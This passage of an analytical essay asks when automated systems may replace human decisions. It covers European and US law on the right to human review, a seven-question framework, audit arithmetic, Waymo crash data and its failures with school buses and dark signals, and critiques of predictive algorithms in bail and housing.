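The four arguments support different laws. *The right to human decision* distinguishes the rights to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to choose a human decision-maker instead, and to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. The arguments from answerability and individual consideration support the right to contest. Only the arguments from right reasons and self-image could easily justify excluding a machine that performs well and whose operator answers for it.

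European law mostly relies on the right to contest. In 1992 the European Commission wrote that "human judgment must have its place", as Zuiderveen Borgesius records in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*. A 1995 directive, which drew on French law, turned this idea into a rule, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that rule in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a state benefit or a bank loan would have such an effect.

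The right has wide exceptions, which *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* lists as the person's consent, necessity for a contract, and authorization by law. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. This may take little. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of an insurer, which can comply by running a telephone line on which a customer can ask a human to reconsider.

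Because of the word "solely", Article 22 also appears not to cover systems that only assist a person. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that companies could more easily automate decisions needed for a contract, even where a person could have made them. The July 2026 law that postponed parts of the AI Act came from a separate proposal.

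Britain has gone further in the same direction. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), its Data (Use and Access) Act permits most fully automated decisions by default, as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A minister can define what counts as meaningful human involvement, and critics expect organizations to use token reviewers.

Since August 2025, Illinois has forbidden anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

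Other states have set different rules. Nevada, which had planned to let AI recommend benefit rulings, passed its own restrictions on AI mental health care in 2025. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human. A later California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

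The Illinois law is the closest of these to Weizenbaum's position, although its emphasis on licensed professionals reflects a concern with answerability more than his fear about self-image. It makes no exception for a chatbot that proves as good as a therapist, but it covers only services offered as therapy. A depressed person in Illinois who cannot find a therapist may still describe her symptoms to a general chatbot, without staff watching over her as they did Therabot's users.

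## How to judge whether a system may replace a person's judgement

Laws such as the one in Illinois specify who may make a few kinds of decisions. For most other decisions, an institution has to judge for itself whether a system may take over. The views in this dispute suggest seven questions it can ask.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What is the decision for, and who says so? | Parker's adequacy for purpose, and the critics who ask whose purpose counts |
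| Which different cases does the encoding treat alike, and what does that cost? | The condition on shared records, and social research on categories |
| Which domain assumptions must hold, and who checks them? | Smith, and Zave and Jackson |
| How would a misfit come to light? | Meehl's broken leg |
| Can the harm be undone? | Smith on missiles, and Weizenbaum on irreversible projects |
| Can the person affected contest the result? | Weizenbaum and Buchanan |
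| How does the system compare with the people who now decide, and not with an ideal judge? | Meehl, Dawes and other defenders of statistical prediction |

The order of the questions matters because an office that can't say what a decision is for can't count errors, so it has no reason to pay for a trial yet. The comparison with people comes last because bad answers to the other questions can make it misleading, as it would have been for the hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) derives a similar set of questions from validity theory, so that developers consider whether a predictive task is legitimate as well as whether their data suit it.

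### Purposes, groupings and assumptions

Smith described how an intention can change as it passes down an organization. In his example, the people want peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without making peace more likely.

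Parliament may create a housing benefit to keep people in their homes, while the manager of the benefits office wants to clear a backlog and the programmer has been told to reduce the number of files that need a clerk. A system could do the programmer's task very well and still be bad at keeping people in their homes. The office should therefore take the purpose from the law, write down how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one wrongful payment, and name the person who approved that number. For a few decisions, such as a criminal sentence, the inquiry may end once the purpose is identified, because part of that purpose may be that a person should judge.

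People can often easily spot the groupings that affect them. The traffic lights of Smith's time detected vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contained too little, so the lights treated a waiting cyclist and an empty road alike. Average waiting times would hardly have shown this, but any cyclist could have explained it. The housing office can ask shelter staff to describe two people who need different decisions, and then check whether their records would differ. If the records would be the same, no rule that uses only the record can be right about both people. The harm depends on how serious each error is as well as how many there are. Ruth's problem affects a handful of people, one of whom may die, while Aisha's may cost thousands of carers a little money.

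For each domain assumption, someone has to be able to notice when it becomes false, because the world keeps changing after an office installs a system. Tom's shelter starts renting out rooms by the month, claimants learn which answers bring more money, and another department begins using the payment records to look for fraud. The shelter's manager knows about the rooms on the first day, but the office's programmers may not hear about them for years. The office can fix this by arranging for the manager to tell the programmers, but not by improving the program.

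An assumption can also fail for only a few minutes. Smith recalled that an operator in the American missile defence system once loaded a computer with a training tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack. That computer then happened to take over from the main machine, and for some tense moments staff took the simulation for a real attack. An annual review of assumptions would not have prevented the mistake.

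### Finding, undoing and contesting mistakes

A misfit looks ordinary in the record, so somebody has to find it by other means. A clerk might ring a random sample of claimants, or a refuge worker might report that the office has sent a letter to the wrong address. Counting approvals is a poor substitute because, as Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a reviewer who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. He cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently along racial lines when risk scores were identical. The rules did not require reasons that a third party could assess, so researchers could see the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

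If the office can undo a mistake, it does less harm and can learn more. Smith wrote that people learn how good their models are by acting, provided they can sense the result, revise their ideas and have "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". If the office underpays Aisha, it can pay her the difference and correct the rule, but if it reveals Ruth's address, it can correct the rule without being able to undo the disclosure. The means of correction can also fail. When staff first recognized the problem with the moon at Thule, they tried to override the alarm but couldn't, because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

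Lumbroso proposes a standard that is useful for people who want to contest a result, though he developed it for AI agents that write software. Every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have changed it, stated so that a third party can test it. Aisha's letter might read: "We used the rate for the district of your postal address. Proof that you pay rent in another district would have changed it." She has a rent book, so she knows what to send, and an adviser can test the claim by entering the same record with the rent book added. If the letter instead assured her that the office had carefully considered all her circumstances, she would have nothing to test, yet it might still persuade her. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

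If the condition in the letter is false, the adviser's test can expose it. Lumbroso's three main examples come from his own work with AI, and he presents them as illustrations, not as evidence that the method gives better results. The standard also helps Ruth less than Aisha, because no condition in Ruth's letter would mention a danger that the office has no field for. She would need a way to tell the office that something is missing from the form.

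To compare the program with clerks, the office should give both the same sample of cases and count delays as well as errors, since a correct payment is little use if it arrives after an eviction. The clerks who now decide may have thirty seconds for each file. If the program beats them, the office has shown that its present arrangement is bad, but not that the program would beat clerks with ten minutes and a telephone. It should therefore also compare the program with the other arrangements it could afford.

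### What testing can show

Suppose the office audits n decisions at random and finds no mistakes. If each decision has a chance p of being wrong, the probability of a clean audit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean audit would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean audits, the failure rate may still be as high as 0.1 per cent. An office that makes 200,000 decisions a year could therefore have up to 200 misfits among them, though the true number may be zero.

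The 200 could also all be the same kind of person. Suppose that one claimant in 1,000 is hiding from a violent partner and that the program mishandles every one of them. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of including none. The office should look for these claimants directly, because it would have to audit about 30,000 random files to find 30 of them. If it found 30 through refuges and the program had handled every case correctly, the office could be fairly confident that the failure rate within the group was no more than about 10 per cent.

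The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the auditors can recognize a mistake, and the audited cases resemble future ones. Three thousand clean audits from the spring are no evidence about rooms that the shelter begins to rent out in the autumn. Strictly, the count also restarts after a significant software update. An office can use the same arithmetic to decide how many files to keep auditing. If a change makes 5 per cent of decisions wrong, an office that audits 60 random files a week has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors in the first week.

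When a single failure can kill hundreds of people, it becomes impossible to test a system for long enough to show that it is safe enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software such as aircraft controls, for which engineers may want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need about 34 years.

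Butler and Finelli examined two ways round this. Engineers can record how the time between failures lengthens as they fix faults, and extrapolate, but they found that this also requires far too much testing. Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of the program and let the majority decide. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Confirming that versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

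The argument shows only that testing alone can't establish that aircraft software is safe enough, not that the software is unsafe. This complicates Smith's view that a proof is at best extra insurance on top of experience. For failures this rare, nobody can gather enough experience before relying on the system, so engineers depend on proofs, simple designs and the domain assumptions behind them. If none of these is convincing, an institution can still limit what the system is able to do.

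### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars make decisions that can kill people, and they have driven far enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison that the company lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compares the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes involving the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any injury, with a suspected serious injury, and with an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with injuries were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99)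 and crashes with airbag deployments 91 per cent rarer (76 to 98). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that is not yet peer reviewed, supports this finding. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. This is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases as crashes. Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, range 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent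 lower, partly because nearly half the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside.

Waymo has since reported that, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the data so that others can check them.

These studies cannot show whether Waymo reduces deaths. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but by the 3/n rule its true rate could still have been nearly three times the human one. It would have needed about 136 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to the human rate, and any death would have raised that number. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant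 result on deaths.

The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, but they add that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a system "safe". Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, and Waymo knows of no public data for making one with taxi drivers. The results also apply only to the places studied. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, but that rate is based on only two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to support a conclusion either way.

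### A good average and a bad class of cases

In most circumstances, American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. By early December 2025, Austin's school district had reported that Waymos drove past stopped buses 19 times that school year, once while a pupil was still in the road. None of these incidents appears in the crash statistics, because the cars hit nobody. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticizes the study by Teoh and colleagues for leaving out such incidents. The study also leaves out cases where taxis block emergency vehicles.

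Even if such a fault did cause crashes, the average might barely move. The overall ratio of a system's crash rate to the human rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each w is the share of human crashes that happen in one kind of situation, and each r is the system's crash rate in that situation divided by the human rate there. Suppose that one kind of situation accounts for 0.1 per cent of human crashes and that the system is ten times as dangerous as a person in it, but has only a fifth of the human crash rate everywhere else. Then R = 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.21. The system would have 79 per cent fewer crashes than people instead of 80 per cent, and nobody would notice the difference within the margins of error.

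More data can settle the matter if they include a category for the situation. Teoh and colleagues estimated Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but from only three crashes, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures, which count only crashes with injuries, show nine with cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for automated and human drivers. This requires no mileage data, so it can cover companies that do not publish any, but it cannot show whether a type of crash has become more or less frequent. Neither approach has a separate category for stopped school buses.

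Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations. The federal regulator had opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going round a stopped bus. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. One correction can reach every car, which is an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be corrected this way. But the correction has to work, and five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had told the district about an earlier update that was supposed to fix the problem.

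The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different kind of fault. It affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

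The arrangement depended on the domain assumption that unusual cases arrive a few at a time. Thousands of successful trips past single broken signals would not have tested this assumption, because each car could get help within seconds as long as the others did not need it. The independence condition in the 3/n rule also matters here, because the cars share their software and remote staff, so a single event can stop many of them at once. Human drivers may make more mistakes at dark signals, but they do not depend on a shared remote staff.

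Waymo said that it would give its cars information about power cuts and revise the rule for requesting confirmation. A company can also withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its taxis could not handle floods. Monitoring and recall can thus repair a fault that people notice and engineers can correct, but they cannot undo irreparable harm that the fault has already caused, such as when a car hits a child.

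Monitoring also depends on companies keeping honest and usable records. Another company, Cruise, did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and read descriptions that companies had partly redacted. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend that the regulator require every company to report its mileage by month and place. Only Waymo now does this in enough detail for this kind of study.

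Being able to contest a decision matters less with a driverless taxi than with a system that decides benefit claims. People don't appeal against individual driving decisions such as lane changes, and an injured pedestrian can make a claim against the company, which has detailed recordings of the crash. On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars may replace the average driver in the cities and on the kinds of road where researchers have compared the two, as long as someone outside the company keeps checking the cars and can order them off the road.

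### Predicting what a person will do

Courts, employers and child-protection agencies use programs for a very different job: predicting what will happen to a particular person and deciding her case accordingly. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this predictive optimization and raise seven objections to it. They examined eight consequential systems, including ones that predict crime, and found that all seven objections applied to every system and that redesigning the systems would not easily remove the objections. The table compares these objections with the case of the taxis.

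| Objection | Predicting a person's future | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Knowing who will probably lose her home does not show whom a grant would save | A car that expects a child to step out can brake |
| The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Injuries are close to what matters |
| Training data differ from the cases the system meets | People and policies change | Roads and weather change, but engineers can test the car again |
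| The future may be unpredictable | The forecast covers months or years | The forecast covers seconds |
| Accuracy differs between groups | The faults are often in the records and in society | Engineers can measure how well the car detects different people |
| Giving people a real chance to contest the result uses up the savings | Each case may need a hearing | Few people need one |
| People change their behaviour to suit the program | Applicants may learn what scores well | Other drivers may exploit a cautious car |

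A system that predicts accurately can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose a housing office can afford grants for 100 tenants. In one group of 100, each tenant has an 80 per cent chance of eviction, which a grant would reduce to 75 per cent. In another group of 100, each has a 40 per cent chance, which a grant would reduce to 10 per cent. A program that correctly picks the tenants at highest risk would prevent about five evictions, but helping the other group would prevent about 30. Better predictions of eviction would not fix this. The office would have to find out how much grants reduce the risk for different tenants, preferably by a randomized trial.

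There is also good evidence that prediction has limits. In a study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020), 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families, including eviction, from thousands of facts that researchers had collected over the children's lives. The best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. Researchers might do better with other data or methods, but an agency should not assume that it can predict someone's future accurately just because it has a large file on her.

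Defenders of prediction can reply that somebody has to make these decisions anyway, and that a judge who decides on bail is also predicting. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program predicted better than judges did. This reply is strong when the law requires a prediction and the only choice is who makes it, but often there are other choices. In a study that Alissa Fishbane and colleagues published in 2020, New York City reduced missed court dates by 13 to 21 per cent through clearer summons forms and text-message reminders. Kleinberg and colleagues had estimated a reduction of up to 24.7 per cent for their program. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies covered different defendants, but clearer forms and reminders do not involve jailing anyone on the basis of a prediction.

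Another reply is that a wrong prediction does little harm if the agency uses it only to offer help. A pupil who gets unneeded tutoring loses only a little time. Perdomo and colleagues (2023) studied such a system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out and may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, though the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could have directed help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts instead of individual pupils. So even if wrong predictions do little harm, making predictions about individuals may not be worthwhile.

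Some of the objections also apply to taxis and to human judges, so they cannot disqualify every system they apply to. They are most serious when several apply at once. An agency that jails someone because of a forecast prevents her from proving it wrong and may never discover its mistake, whereas a taxi company learns of most of its crashes within seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, which seems right for decisions that punish people.

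### Where the verdicts still differ

Honest answers to all seven questions would reduce the parties' disagreement but not end it. They disagree least about driverless taxis. Smith's concern about unforeseen situations is a reason to monitor the cars and limit where they drive. Weizenbaum's concerns hardly arise, because a passenger does not need her driver to understand her. Social researchers may still object to the purpose of the taxis. Streetsblog argues that cities would save more lives by investing in public transport, and comparing driverless cars with human drivers cannot settle that.

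They disagree more about bail. A defender of statistical prediction would accept a program that jails fewer people without increasing missed hearings. Wang and colleagues would ask why the court is choosing between forecasts at all. Weizenbaum would exclude the program even if it passed every test.

The housing office may face the hardest disagreement. Suppose its program makes 1,000 fewer mistakes a year than the clerks, most of them worth a few pounds a week, but sends three letters a year to addresses where violent men will find them. Someone who judges by totals might install the program and try to reduce the number of dangerous letters. Someone who gives priority to the worst harm would refuse to install it until Ruth's letters go by another route. More audits could check the figure of three, but the office would still have to decide how many small mistakes it must prevent to justify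 making one that it cannot undo.
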